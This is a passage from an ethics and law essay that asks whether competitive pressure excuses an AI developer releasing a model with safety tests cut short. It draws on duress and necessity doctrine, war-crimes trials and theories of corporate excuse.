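Colburn agrees with this standard and argues that nothing else should count. Suppose a strong swimmer sees a baby drowning in a pond and jumps in because it would be wrong not to. If moral unacceptability counted, the swimmer would be acting non-voluntarily, and we couldn't praise him for the rescue. Colburn therefore counts only serious harm to the chooser, or to people whose well-being she treats as her own. The harm must be more than we could reasonably expect her to bear. He adds that each alternative must be unacceptable on its own merits, so a decent option doesn't become unacceptable because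 a much better one is available.

Olsaretti disagreed, arguing that the moral character of the options can also affect whether a choice is voluntary. Colburn's own example shows why someone might agree with her. Carlos takes a job that exposes him to dangerous pesticides because his only other options are to starve or to grow coca for the drug trade. Many people would say his circumstances forced him into the job, even though he could have lived comfortably by growing coca. Colburn says Carlos chose voluntarily, since otherwise we couldn't praise him for refusing to grow it. He adds that we can have other reasons to improve Carlos's working conditions. Colburn's view is more useful for judging blame, because if someone acts as she thinks morality requires, we should ask whether she was right rather than excuse her for having had no choice.

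A company that waits might go bankrupt, lose its leading position, or lose influence over how the technology develops. The dispute between Olsaretti and Colburn affects how we should treat each of these losses.

Bankruptcy comes closest to what Olsaretti had in mind, but a company has no need for food or shelter. Its employees, investors and founders would suffer instead. Some of them might fall below a decent standard of living, but a researcher with three other job offers would not. A founder might sincerely treat her employees' welfare as her own, and Colburn's standard allows for this, but she would need to show that they faced serious harm and not just a change of employer.

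Falling from first place to second is an acceptable outcome for a company on either view, because it still has customers and can still pay its staff. First place may be worth billions more, but that doesn't make second place unacceptable, only worse by comparison.

A leader who says she would otherwise have lost influence is arguing that her decision was right, since the people who may suffer from that loss are mostly outside her company. On Colburn's view, she acted voluntarily and is fully responsible, and she deserves praise if she was right. Olsaretti leaves more room to say that she was forced, but the leader would still have to show that the loss of influence would have been bad for the world, which requires evidence about what the other companies would do.

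A leader may reply that one loss leads to the next, so a company that falls to second place loses investors, then researchers, and closes after a few years. Colburn discusses a heavy drinker who will die early unless he gives up. Colburn thinks that a long-term choice is non-voluntary only if the step the person takes now is non-voluntary, and one more drink probably won't kill the drinker. Similarly, a company that finishes the tests on one model may lose some customers but survive, even if always releasing last would ruin it. The company can plead ruin only at a release where one more delay would be fatal.

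### Whether the pressure was the reason

Wendy's case shows that having had no alternative isn't enough. Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) gives the classic argument for this, rejecting the principle that a person is responsible for what he did only if he could have done otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) lists "I had no choice" among the everyday defences that seem to rely on this principle.

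Frankfurt imagines a man called Jones who decides to do something for his own reasons. Someone then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it, and Jones does it. Whether we should hold him responsible depends on why he did it.

- One version of Jones is so stubborn that he always does what he has decided, whatever it costs. He ignores the threat, which therefore does nothing to reduce his responsibility.
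- Another Jones panics. He forgets his earlier decision and acts from fear alone. He may be responsible for having made the decision, but he is hardly responsible for the act.
- A third Jones takes the threat seriously and would have given in to it. But he acts for his original reasons, just as he would have if nobody had threatened him. Frankfurt holds him as responsible as if there had been no threat.

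A critic could say that the third Jones was still able to defy the threat and take the penalty, so Frankfurt added a fourth Jones, who has no such option. A man called Black wants Jones to do something and is ready to make him do it if he is about to decide otherwise. Jones decides by himself to do it, so Black never intervenes. Frankfurt concludes that Jones is fully responsible even though he could not have done otherwise. Philosophers interested in free will care most about the fourth case, but the third is enough for judging companies, since a company can always decline to release a model.

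Suppose the developer's board decided in January to release its model in March with half the tests done, because it wanted the model to dominate a trade fair. In February the rival announced its own date. When somebody objects to the early release, the chief executive cites the rival. The pressure is real, and it might have changed the board's mind if the board had planned to wait. But the board chose the early release because of the trade fair, so the pressure does not excuse the release. Frankfurt calls a person disingenuous if he pleads that he couldn't have acted differently when he knows that this was not why he acted.

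In real cases, motives are usually mixed. A leader who fears her rivals may also want money, fame from a discovery, or the success of a mission she believes in. We then need to know whether competition led her to act or only added pressure to do what she was already going to do.

Nozick required only that avoiding the threatened consequence be part of the victim's reason for acting. Frankfurt is stricter, and thinks a person escapes responsibility only if he acted "only because he could not have done otherwise". Colburn agrees that someone acts voluntarily if she has a second motive that would have been enough by itself. But having another wish does not by itself rule out the excuse, since Frankfurt allows that a person may really want to do something and still do it only because he has to. A chief executive might look forward to her bonus and yet release the model only to save the company.

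The hardest case is one in which she needed both motives. She would have waited to release the model if either the rival or the bonus had been absent. By Frankfurt's standard she has no excuse, and this seems right, because she would have resisted the pressure if she hadn't also wanted the money. Still, she wouldn't have released the model without the pressure, and it may lower the blame she deserves.

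To find out which motive the leader acted on, we can ask what the leader would have done without a rival. This can mislead us about someone like the Jones who panicked, since he acted from fear but would have done the same thing without the threat. A board that debates a release for three weeks is unlikely to have panicked, so for companies the question is usually a good guide. Board minutes can show whether the directors chose the date before they knew the rival's. If the rival postpones its release and the developer still releases on the planned date, fear of the rival was probably not the main reason.

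Suppose the chief executive can show that she wanted to finish the tests and gave them up only because of the rival's date. Nobody coerced her, since the rival demanded nothing and took nothing that belonged to her company, so whether she has an excuse depends on how bad waiting would have been. If the company would have closed in April, she may have an excuse, but we would still have to weigh that loss against the danger to other people, as courts do when a defendant pleads duress. If the company would only have had fewer customers for a few months, she had an acceptable alternative and should have taken it.

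## What the law of duress and necessity demands

A court has to convict or acquit, so it cannot leave open, as a philosopher can, how strong a threat must be to excuse someone. Judges and legislators have therefore had to decide what kinds of threat count, what the threat must endanger, and whether some crimes are too serious for such a plea. They mostly use two pleas, duress and necessity. Duress is the plea that the defendant did wrong because of a threat that nobody could expect a reasonably firm person to resist. Necessity is the plea that the act was the only way to avoid a greater evil.

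A developer that releases a half-tested model may break no criminal law, so its chief executive will probably never plead duress or necessity in court. The legal tests are still worth borrowing because courts developed them by judging both true and false claims of having had no choice. But courts also want to deter crime and make false excuses difficult, so they sometimes reject a plea from someone who deserves little blame.

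### The elements of duress

Section 2.09 of the *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a model for state legislatures, gives a widely used definition of duress. A defendant has the defence if someone compelled her to commit the offence by using or threatening unlawful force against her or another person, and a person of reasonable firmness in her situation would have been unable to resist.

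Duress requires unlawful force or the threat of it. A robber's gun qualifies. A police officer's threat to handcuff a suspect does not, because the force is lawful. A rival that cuts its prices or releases a better product uses no force and usually breaks no law.

The force must also be against somebody's body, though not necessarily the defendant's. The encyclopedia entry *Excuse* mentions a chiropractor who filed false medical claims and said that a gangster would have killed him otherwise. If the gangster had only threatened to burn down the empty clinic, section 2.09 would not help the chiropractor, even if the fire would have ruined him. New York's version, in the New York State Senate's *Duress*, is narrower and requires "unlawful physical force" that has already begun or is imminent.

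Under the standard of reasonable firmness, the defence does not depend on how easily a particular defendant gives in. Jurors can consider her age, health and strength, but not unusual timidity. Similarly, we could consider a chief executive's debts and deadlines, but not an unusual dread of coming second.

Finally, the threat must be what made the defendant act, which is the point of Frankfurt's Jones cases. She must also not have recklessly put herself in a situation where such a threat was probable.

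The drafters' commentary justifies the defence by saying it would be "hypocritical" to hold a defendant to a standard that judges could not claim they would meet themselves. The commentary that the Hawaii State Legislature publishes with its duress section adds that the defendant still acts voluntarily, since her conduct results from her "conscious determination". Aristotle said much the same about the captain. Hawaii's commentary also says that criminal law should not condemn what most people would do in similar circumstances.

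That last thought is risky in a competitive industry, because if every company cuts its testing short when a rival gets close, most people in the chief executive's position would do what she did, and each company's haste would help excuse the others'. Australian federal law avoids this problem by requiring the response to the threat to be reasonable. According to a guide from the Australian Attorney-General's Department, this implies that people must sometimes endure the threatened harm. Under that test, the chief executive can't defend herself by showing that many others gave in.

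The defences of duress and necessity cover threats to a person's body but usually not threats to her property or livelihood. One reason is that a court, an insurer or a new employer can often make up for a financial loss, but not for a death. Threats to livelihood are also very common. A clerk whose manager will dismiss him unless he falsifies an invoice is in real difficulty, but if that were a complete defence, a great deal of ordinary fraud would go unpunished. And if a larger threatened loss excused more harm, the owner of a company worth $10 billion could do more harm to protect it than a shopkeeper could do to protect his shop.

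### Necessity and the weighing of evils

A plea of necessity can rest on danger to property. The encyclopedia entry *Justification* quotes section 3.02 of the Model Penal Code, which covers conduct that the actor believes necessary to avoid an evil to herself or someone else. The evil must be greater than the one that the law against her conduct aims to prevent, and the legislature must not already have ruled the defence out. The evil doesn't have to be threatened or caused by another person, so someone may burn a neighbour's field to stop a wildfire from reaching a village.

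The judge or jury, not the defendant, decides at trial which evil is greater, according to *Understanding Criminal Law* (Carolina Academic Press, 2022). A chief executive's sincere belief that her company's survival matters more than public safety would not help her if a jury disagreed. Some legislatures add conditions, and the Hawaii State Legislature's *Choice of evils* also requires the harm to be imminent. Hoffheimer found in *Codifying Necessity* that the US federal government and most states have refused to enact any general necessity defence, so section 3.02 has more influence among scholars than in courtrooms.

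A defendant who pleads necessity has to show that she prevented more harm than she caused, but a defendant who pleads duress does not. If a kidnapper threatens to break a man's arm unless he helps rob several families of their savings, the robbery may well be the greater evil, but a jury could still decide that a reasonably firm person would have helped.

In the Aristotle section's example, an early release was worth $20 million to the developer and imposed an expected cost of $10 million on other people. The developer's larger gain doesn't establish necessity, because most of the $20 million is revenue that customers would otherwise pay to the rival. Losing that revenue to a rival is hardly an evil from the public's point of view. If the developer waits, the public loses a few weeks' use of a slightly better model or a cheaper one. The value of that use should be weighed against the $10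 million, and it could easily be smaller.

### Killing to survive

In July 1884 the English yacht *Mignonette* sank in a storm, leaving her crew of four in an open boat with two tins of turnips and no fresh water. On the twentieth day Thomas Dudley and Edwin Stephens killed the ship's boy, Richard Parker, who was already very weak. All three remaining men ate his body, although the third had declined to be involved in the killing, according to the summary *Regina v Dudley and Stephens*. A passing ship rescued them four days later.

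The jury found that the men would probably have died if they had not eaten the boy, and that he would probably have died before them. It also found that killing him was no more necessary than killing any of the others. It left the judges to decide whether the killing was murder.

In *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens*, Lord Coleridge held that the killing was murder. One of his arguments is weak. He says that a ship might have come the next day or never, and that in either case the killing achieved nothing. But a ship actually came after four days, by which time the men would probably have died without the killing.

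His better argument is that if necessity could justify killing an innocent person, the man who stood to gain would judge both how great the necessity was and whose life to take. Here the men killed the youngest and weakest. Grove, one of the other judges, added that if this killing was justified and no rescue came, two of the survivors could justifiably kill the third, and the stronger of those two could then kill the weaker, so that three people might die to give the fourth a chance of surviving.

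A company deciding how much risk to impose is in a similar position, though it has far less at stake. It estimates the danger to itself, the danger to others and the value of going first, and it profits if those estimates support going ahead. Asking an outside evaluator to check them would address part of Coleridge's objection.

Coleridge did not claim that he would have behaved better than the prisoners. "We are often compelled to set up standards we cannot reach ourselves", he wrote. The Model Penal Code's drafters later called setting such standards hypocritical. He passed the death sentence and left any mercy to the Crown, which reduced the sentence to six months in prison. The men had no legal defence, but hardly anyone can have thought they deserved what an ordinary murderer deserves. Lyons (2013) contrasts Coleridge's view with the Model Penal Code, under which killing innocent people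 is sometimes lawful.

### A killing that refusal would not have prevented

Dudley and Stephens could have let the boy live, but when a young soldier called Dražen Erdemović was ordered to kill in July 1995, refusing would probably have saved nobody. According to the International Crimes Database's *The Prosecutor v. Dražen Erdemović*, the Bosnian Serb Army had attacked the enclave of Srebrenica, separated the Muslim men from the women and children, and taken the men to execution sites. Erdemović's unit carried out some of the shootings. He said that he refused at first, and that his superiors told him to line up with the victims if he felt sorry for them. He estimated that he shot about 70 people.

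Erdemovic confessed and pleaded guilty before the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY). In October 1997 its appeals judges ruled, by three to two, that "duress does not afford a complete defence" to a soldier who has killed innocent people (ICTY press release, *Erdemovic case*, 1997). They also found that he had not understood his plea when he made it. He pleaded guilty again in 1998 and received five years, half his original sentence.

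The majority relied on the reasoning in *Joint Separate Opinion of Judge McDonald and Judge Vohrah* (1997). The two judges found no settled international rule about duress and killing, so they asked which rule would have the best effects. The laws of war exist to protect people who can't protect themselves, and a soldier who knows that duress is no defence has more reason to resist the threat. They also thought it fair to expect more firmness from soldiers than from civilians. A court could still reduce the sentence because of the threat.

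Cassese (1997), in *Separate and Dissenting Opinion of Judge Cassese*, objected that if there is no special rule for killing, the general rule on duress applies. He gave that rule four conditions:

1. The defendant acted under an immediate threat of severe and irreparable harm to life or limb.
2. He had no adequate way of averting it.
3. The crime was not out of proportion to the threatened evil.
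4. He did not voluntarily bring the situation about.

The third condition is the hardest to meet. Cassese doubts that anyone can meet it by killing one innocent person to save himself, since a judge can't say that one death is a lesser evil than another. But if the victims will die whatever the defendant does, refusing only adds his own death to theirs. Cassese imagines a driver who discovers that he has brought prisoners to a place of execution. The executioners want him to be too implicated to talk, so they tell him to shoot one of the prisoners or die himself. Cassese says the law should not "require mankind to perform acts of martyrdom".

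Cassese also argues that a lighter sentence does not solve the problem, because any conviction means that the driver should have acted differently, which Cassese thinks may be untrue.

Cassese's view is more convincing as an account of blame. The majority argues mainly from the effects of announcing a rule, and a rule with good effects can still condemn someone who did all we could ask. The weak point in his view is the evidence, because nearly everyone in a firing squad can say that the others would have fired anyway, and Cassese concedes that a court might find the claim too speculative.

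Cassese's argument does not help the chief executive in the eight-week case, even though her rival will release its model whatever she does. The driver in Cassese's argument can argue both that the victims will die anyway and that he will die if he refuses. A volunteer in the same firing squad can argue only the first, and Cassese would not excuse him. The chief executive can't argue even that the same harm will happen anyway, since the rival's release may not expose people to the same attacks.

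Cassese mentions some evidence that can help a court decide whether a plea of duress is sincere. Someone who acted against his will is more likely to report what he did at the earliest opportunity. Also, the lower a soldier's rank, the less likely he is to have had a real choice. For a company, this suggests asking whether its leaders promptly disclosed the tests they had skipped, and being more ready to believe a junior engineer than the executive who set the date.

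### Industrialists who wanted more labour

Few courts have considered what wrongs pressure can excuse in people who run businesses. The best-known cases are the American military trials of German industrialists after the Second World War, for crimes that included using slave labour. Only the structure of their plea is relevant here, because releasing a model early is nowhere near as grave as forcing prisoners to work under threat of death.

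Friedrich Flick controlled a large coal and steel group. Prosecutors charged him and five associates with employing conscripted foreign workers, concentration camp inmates and prisoners of war. *The Flick Trial*, a volume of the UN War Crimes Commission's law reports, sets out the December 1947 judgment. The judges found that objecting to the allocation of these workers was futile and dangerous, because the regime treated anything that slowed war production as sabotage and sometimes punished it with death. Their test of necessity, taken from an American textbook, required that the act was done to avoid a serious and irreparable evil, that there was no other adequate means of escape, and that the remedy was not out of proportion to the evil.

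Four defendants, Steinbrinck, Burkart, Kaletsch and Terberger, met the test and were acquitted on this charge. Flick and Bernhard Weiss failed it and were convicted. With Flick's knowledge and approval, Weiss had obtained a larger production quota of freight cars for one of their plants and had helped to procure a large number of Russian prisoners to build them. The idea came from the plant's management. *United States v Krupp* (1948) quotes the judgment's finding that the two men acted "for the purpose of keeping the plant as near capacity production as possible". All six defendants lived under the same reign of terror, but it was not why Flick and Weiss sought the larger quota.

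The judges assessed each charge separately. Flick and Steinbrinck had also given money to Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, through a circle of businessmen. Flick suggested he saw his membership as a kind of insurance. The judges found no evidence of compulsion here, and noted that some members had left the circle and were still alive.

In the Krupp case, Alfried Krupp and eleven officials of his armaments firm made a similar plea. They said that the government had fixed their production quotas, that no other labour was available, and that refusing would have brought dire consequences. The judges rejected the plea even assuming that the regime was as oppressive as the defendants said.

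The Krupp judges rejected the necessity defence mainly because they did not think the defendants' will had been "overpowered". Compulsion must make the accused do "what otherwise he would not have done". Necessity does not justify his conduct if his will "coincides with the will of those from whom the alleged compulsion emanates". The Flick judges had found that, apart from the freight-car episode, the defendants in their case did not want to employ forced labour, whereas the Krupp judges found an "ardent desire" for it.

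The other reason was proportion. According to the law report, the judges thought that the worst likely result of disobedience was that Krupp would have lost his plant and the others their posts. This is the reporter's summary, not a quotation, so it is weak authority for a general rule that losing a business can never be enough. In the full judgment, the Nuernberg Military Tribunal went further and said that even in a concentration camp the defendants would have been no worse off than the thousands of people they exposed to death and injury every day. The judges also noticed that the defendants contradicted themselves by saying they dared not disobey while claiming credit for defying the Gestapo, the secret police, to help their workers.

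The tribunal that tried directors of the chemical company I.G. Farben relied on Flick too, in a passage that the Mazal Library reproduces, and asked whether the defendants still had any "moral choice".

In these judgments, the courts distinguished what the pressure required from what the defendants did beyond that. The developer in the eight-week case skips three weeks of tests only to be first, so for those weeks it is in the same position as Weiss, who asked for a larger quota than the authorities had set.

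The Krupp defendants also argued that the emergency in the German war economy justified seizing property in occupied countries. The judges replied that the people who wrote the rules of war knew that one side would be losing, and that if a country could ignore the rules whenever it thought its own situation critical, there would be no rules left. The International Committee of the Red Cross reprints both the argument and the reply in its case study *United States v. Alfried Krupp et al*.

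The same reasoning can be applied to many safety commitments. Suppose the developer promised eight weeks of testing when it already had several rivals. It made the promise for a competitive market, so the promise was supposed to hold even when a competing model arrived. The developer could have written in an exception for that event, and customers would then have known how far they could rely on the promise.

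### Economic duress and hard bargaining

Contract law gives more relief than criminal law to people who act under threats to their business. Under the doctrine of economic duress, a victim can have a contract set aside if the other party used illegitimate economic pressure to force them into it and they had no reasonable alternative.

In the English case *Atlas Express v Kafco* (1989), a small company, Kafco, had won an order to supply basketware to Woolworths, a large chain of shops. A haulier, Atlas, agreed to deliver the goods for £1.10 a carton, expecting at least 400 cartons in each load. The first load had only 200. Atlas then refused to carry any more unless Kafco agreed to pay at least £440 a load. Kafco could not find another haulier in time, and losing the Woolworths order would have been disastrous, so it signed under protest. The judge held that Atlas could not enforce the new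 terms because it had threatened to break its existing contract, which it had no right to do.

In *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel* (2021), a travel agency depended almost entirely on selling one airline's tickets. The airline gave notice that it would end their contract and offered a new one only if the agency gave up its claims to unpaid commission. The agency signed because it would otherwise have gone out of business. The UK Supreme Court upheld the agreement because the threat was lawful and the airline genuinely believed that it did not owe the money. The judges accepted that a lawful threat can amount to duress, but only rarely, since businesses constantly put lawful pressure on one another.

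The two weaker parties were in similar danger, but the cases differed in whether the stronger party was entitled to do what it threatened. Wertheimer's moral baseline gives the same results, and offering a better product than a rival is not wrong under either standard.

If the developer's lenders threatened to break their loan agreement, a court might set aside any new terms they extracted. But that would only settle matters between the developer and its lenders. The people endangered by an early release would keep their own claim, like the neighbours who bought the farmer's contaminated fruit.

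### Whether duress justifies or only excuses

Most legal scholars think that necessity justifies an act and duress excuses it. The Model Penal Code's arrangement suggests the same view, since it puts necessity (section 3.02) in its article on justification and duress (section 2.09) in a different article. The earlier case of the courier with a knife at his ribs shows why this view is attractive. A bystander would be right to stop the van, which is hard to explain if the courier is right to drive it.

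Peter Westen and James Mangiafico argued in *The Criminal Defense of Duress* (2003) that duress is a justification, not an excuse. An argument for their conclusion can start from the person of reasonable firmness. Insanity excuses people because something is wrong with their capacity to choose, but a defendant who pleads duress has no such defect. She understands her situation and does what a reasonably firm person would do. If we can't say that she should have acted differently, it is hard to say what she did wrong.

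Defenders of this view also have a reply about the bystander. The Krupp judges mention German writers who hold that necessity sets one privilege against another, so two people can each be permitted to do what the other is permitted to prevent. This works well for the cyclist, who may protect herself even if the courier may drive on. It works less well for the bystander, who is in no danger himself and would seem to have no reason to take the cyclist's side if both she and the courier were acting permissibly.

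Duress is more plausibly an excuse than a justification in the cases where it matters most. When a defendant prevents more harm than she causes, necessity can already justify her act. She needs a separate defence of duress when she causes at least as much harm as she prevents, and the victim can then fairly say that she should have refused, even if few people would have.

If the chief executive pleads something like duress, she admits that the release was wrong on the excuse view, but not on Westen and Mangiafico's view. She has to pass the same test on either view.

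### The eight-week release and the legal tests

| Legal element | Question for the court | The developer's early release |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful force (duress) | Did anyone use or threaten it? | No. The rival plans a lawful release. |
| Danger to a person (duress) | Did the threat put someone's life or body at risk? | No. It put sales at risk. |
| Reasonable firmness (duress) | Could a reasonably firm person have held out? | Probably, unless waiting would have closed the company. |
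| Greater evil (necessity) | Did the act avoid more harm than it risked? | Nobody has shown this. Sales lost to a rival are not a loss to the public. |
| No adequate alternative (both pleas, in the post-war cases and Cassese's test) | Was there another way out? | Yes. The developer could have released on the rival's date with three weeks of tests done, or only to vetted users. |
| Effect on the will (Flick and Krupp) | Would the defendant have refused without the pressure? | Perhaps, for five of the skipped weeks. The developer skipped the other three to be first. |
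| Illegitimate pressure (economic duress) | Did someone threaten what they had no right to do? | The rival did not. The lenders did if they threatened to break their contract. |

The release fails most of these tests, but some of the failures matter less morally than legally. Under section 2.09 a defendant must have faced another person's unlawful force, but someone fleeing a flood can be just as frightened as someone fleeing a gunman, and seems just as excusable. English courts have recognised this since the 1980s in a defence called duress of circumstances, though only for threats of death or serious injury. It would be strange to blame the chief executive more because the threat came from a market rather than a gangster. Her blame should depend on how much she stood to lose and how much danger she imposed on others.

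Moral excuse can also cover losses that criminal courts exclude. Suppose the engineer whose manager will fire her unless she signs a false safety report relies on her employer's insurance to pay for her child's expensive medical treatment. The manager threatens no force, so the engineer has no defence under section 2.09 if signing is a crime. Many of us would still excuse her, or blame her very little, especially if she told someone the truth as soon as she safely could. Courts have reason to worry that other employees would invent similar stories, but that worry doesn't justify blaming an engineer whose story is true.

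The chief executive can't simply use this excuse, because she would still have an income and probably a job if her company came second. Even if waiting would have destroyed the company, much of the loss would fall on investors who had accepted the risk of losing their money.

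## Market competition as an excuse for firms

If waiting ruined the company in the eight-week case, its chief executive would probably find another job, but the company would be gone, so perhaps it has an excuse that she lacks. Firms sometimes hint at such an excuse. Dermot Gleeson, a former chairman of Allied Irish Banks, told an Irish parliamentary inquiry in 2015 that if his bank had stopped lending during the boom, its competitors would have met the same customers within a week, "with glee". Silver and Garofalo quote him in *Excusing Corporate Wrongdoing and The State of Nature*, though they note that he was not quite admitting a wrong or asking for an excuse. They also recognize that if fierce competition excuses a bank, it might excuse almost any firm for almost anything.

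### Rules that would make one "prey to others"

The philosophical version of this excuse comes from Hobbes. In *Leviathan* he imagines people with no government over them, a condition philosophers call the state of nature. Nobody there can count on others to keep promises or refrain from violence, so people have to protect themselves. Hobbes thinks moral rules still bind them in conscience, which means they must want to keep the rules and do so when it is safe. But a person who kept the rules while nobody else did would make himself "prey to others" and bring about his own ruin, and Hobbes says nobody has to do that.

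For Hobbes, the state of nature is a relation between particular parties. Two families with no common ruler are in it with respect to each other, and so are independent countries, but the members of each family are not, because the father rules them. Since the relation can hold between some parties and not others, one can ask whether it holds between competing firms.

Kavka (1983), in *When Two 'Wrongs' Make a Right*, applied Hobbes's idea to business. He saw much of morality as a set of restraints that everyone accepts because everyone gains from them. He distinguished offensive violations, in which someone breaks such a rule to get ahead of people who keep it, from defensive violations, in which someone breaks it to avoid losing out to people who already break it. Defensive violations are often permissible. For example, if two distrustful rivals are stuck in a lift, each pointing a loaded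 gun at the other, each may do so while the other does, although it would normally be wrong.

One of Kavka's business cases concerns Italian companies, which at the time understated their profits by 30 to 70 percent as an opening bid in a negotiation with the tax office. The manager of an American bank's Italian subsidiary insisted on reporting its true profits, and the bank had to pay more than its fair share. Kavka admired the manager's honesty but denied that morality required it.

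He put four restrictions on defensive violations:

1. No effective legal authority prevents the rivals' violations.
2. The firm is weak enough for those violations to threaten its survival.
3. Closing the firm would seriously damage the vital interests of its owners or employees. A corporation has no significant right to survive for its own sake.
4. What these people would lose outweighs the harm to innocent bystanders and to competitors who still keep the rule, including the unfairness to those competitors.

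Restriction 4 matters most in practice. In Kavka's modified lift case, the lift is full of children, and it is no longer clear that either man may keep his gun raised. Kavka also points out that a firm that pays bribes because some rivals do itself takes unfair advantage of any rival that refuses. If enough firms follow, the rule collapses. He thinks prominent firms have a special responsibility to keep the rules, since others are more likely to copy them.

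The early release in the eight-week case may not even be defensive. If the rival tested its model properly, the developer that skips tests gets ahead of a company that followed the rule. If the rival skipped its tests too, the release is closer to a defensive violation, but the people it exposes to cyberattacks are bystanders, like the children in the lift.

Ronald Green took up a similar defence in 1991, proposing five conditions under which "everyone's doing it" can justify joining in. A reply, *Green and Everybody's Doing It* (1991), remarks that children often try this argument on their parents, without success. The parents are right to reject it if the child means only that the rule is unpopular. But the Italian manager could have made the better argument that the rule no longer protected anyone who kept it and that being the only one to keep it was costly.

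In 2018, the philosopher Joseph Heath raised a more serious problem, which is that outsiders can't see whether a firm broke a rule to attack or to defend itself. In a passage that Silver and Garofalo quote, he writes that "everyone regards the actions of everyone else as 'offensive' and their own as 'defensive.'" Every firm then feels entitled to break the rule, which makes the original problem worse. Hobbes's own version is even easier to abuse, because he doesn't require that others have already broken the rule. A firm could break it first just because it can't be sure that others will keep it.

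### When the firm itself asks to be excused

Silver and Garofalo try to rebuild the excuse so that it doesn't depend on how threatened a firm feels. On their account an agent who breaks a moral rule is excused if two conditions hold:

- **No assurance:** the agent cannot count on others to follow the norms that protect it from attack.
- **Necessity:** breaking the rule is necessary to avoid a setback that would probably leave the agent unable to secure its vital interests.

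They count everything a life worth living requires as vital, not only survival. They turn to Hobbes because acting under duress is a response to a particular threat, whereas competition makes a firm's position constantly insecure.

They describe excused agents as "blameworthy but not to be blamed", whereas in common usage a full excuse shows that the agent isn't blameworthy at all. Their explanation of how excuses work seems closer to the common view. We normally infer from a wrongful act that the agent cared too little about the victim, and an excuse blocks that inference. If Jill poisons Mary's tea with powder from a bag that somebody else labelled sugar, we can't conclude that she meant any harm, but then it is hard to say what she is blameworthy for.

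Silver and Garofalo argue that people who work in firms usually can't use the Hobbesian excuse. The state protects them from violence and theft, and in many countries it also provides unemployment benefits and retraining if their employer fails. An employee whose boss tells her to break a rule or be fired may be able to plead duress, but the duress would come from her boss's threat rather than from the market. They also reject an owner's plea that the company is his life's work, because this stretches the idea of a vital interest too far. They grant that the excuse may be open to people in very poor communities whom the state fails to protect.

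Silver and Garofalo say that individuals who carry out a firm's policy can still be blamed. So even if the developer had an excuse for the early release, that excuse would not apply to its chief executive. Silver and Garofalo do not settle whether a manager's duty to her firm could ever justify doing wrong on its behalf.

The firm itself can have the excuse only if it is an agent with its own duties, distinct from those of its staff. Many philosophers accept this for large firms with formal decision procedures, though not for sole traders or small partnerships. The firm must also have vital interests that matter morally in their own right. Few philosophers accept that these interests matter in this way, and many who hold that firms can be responsible for what they do don't accept it. Silver and Garofalo don't endorse the claim either, but they argue that anyone who wants to excuse firms in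 this way must accept it.

It is hard to believe that a firm's survival matters for its own sake. When two companies merge, at least one of them often ceases to exist, but nobody thinks there is a further victim if the staff keep their jobs, the shareholders get a fair price and the customers get the same service. This supports Kavka's view that a firm's survival matters because of the people who depend on it. Silver and Garofalo reply that competition then fails as an excuse, because those people's vital interests are secure. That is true of a well-paid AI researcher, but it may not be true of factory workers in a town with one employer and no unemployment insurance, so a limited form of the excuse could still hold there.

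Assuming firms can have this excuse, Silver and Garofalo limit it to cases where keeping the rule would put the firm at a competitive disadvantage. The disadvantage must be a fact about the market that reasonable managers could recognise. It must also be a net disadvantage, so a firm with higher costs but a much better product should absorb those costs. The firm is not excused if reasonable managers could have seen a less wrongful strategy that would also have avoided the disadvantage. The firm itself has to show that it meets these conditions. Monopolies and firms that their government actively protects can't meet them.

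Silver and Garofalo would excuse even the first firm to adopt an unethical strategy, if going first brings a demonstrated advantage in its industry and the firm had no better way to avoid falling behind. This might excuse the developer in the eight-week case even for the three weeks of tests it skipped to be first. But its rival could use the same market data to claim the same excuse. Heath had complained that outsiders can't check a firm's motives and that everyone ends up feeling entitled to break the rule. Market data makes the excuse easier to check, but in a race where second place is costly, both companies would be entitled to cut their tests under this standard.

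### Fair competition is not an attack

Silver and Garofalo think firms are in the state of nature even where the law works well. Governments allow a firm's rivals to take its customers and drive it into bankruptcy, and write many regulations to encourage this. Silver and Garofalo compare the market to the contest in *The Hunger Games*, where people have to fight for their lives under government rules that don't make anyone safer.

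Hobbes excused people from keeping rules that they couldn't trust others to keep, and this comparison overlooks that condition. Killing another contestant would ordinarily be a terrible wrong, but a company that wins customers with a better product breaks no rule. A firm that loses its customers this way has lost a fair competition, and isn't prey in Hobbes's sense. Contestants also have no choice about taking part, whereas founders start companies because they hope to profit. So the general danger of losing business doesn't excuse a firm. For the excuse to apply, the firm must lack assurance that its rivals will keep the particular rule it wants to break, such as a rule against dumping waste.

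Heath, in *An Adversarial Ethic for Business* (2007), explains why fair competition needs no excuse. He describes competition as a collective action problem that society deliberately leaves unsolved. If the runners in a race train for three hours a day, the less talented ones have a reason to train for four, and then the others have to match them. The most talented runner still wins, so everyone has worked harder for the same result. Society encourages this because spectators get a better race. Likewise, shops that undercut one another lose profit, but their customers pay less, and prices come to reflect how scarce goods are. A firm that puts a rival out of business by selling better goods for less has therefore done nothing wrong that it would need to excuse.

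Competition doesn't permit everything that helps a firm to win. Heath says it provides only "highly specific exemptions" from ordinary morality, which cover strategies that make the competition useful to other people. When one athlete trains harder or takes steroids, the others have to do the same or lose, but steroids damage their health. In Hungary in 1994, paprika makers added ground-up old paint, much of it containing lead, to improve the spice's colour. Shoppers couldn't see the difference, other makers had to do the same to keep up, and many people got lead poisoning. Heath adds that a good athlete doesn't treat an opponent's cheating as permission to cheat, even if she loses.

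A firm's conduct isn't excused just because everyone knows how the industry works, either. Heath cites the philosopher Arthur Applbaum, who points out that someone buying a used car may fully expect the dealer to deceive him about its defects without having agreed to it. The exemptions also apply mainly between firms. Inside a firm, managers have a great deal of power over people who are supposed to cooperate with them, so a chief executive may not mislead her own safety staff, even though she may undercut a rival.

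In the eight-week case, then, the developer needs an excuse for exposing people to dangers it hasn't tested for, but not for working fast, charging less than its rival or taking the rival's customers. Outsiders can't detect those dangers any more easily than Hungarian shoppers could detect the paint.

Hughes's *Breaking the Law Under Competitive Pressure* considers a case in which a rival breaks the law. It imagines a market in widgets, an invented product that buyers choose on price alone. A tax on widgets costs each firm more than its profit margin. One large firm stops paying the tax and cuts its price by more than the others' margin. The honest firms could sue, ask the government for stricter enforcement or organise a boycott. If none of that works and they can't cut their costs, they will probably have to evade the tax or close.

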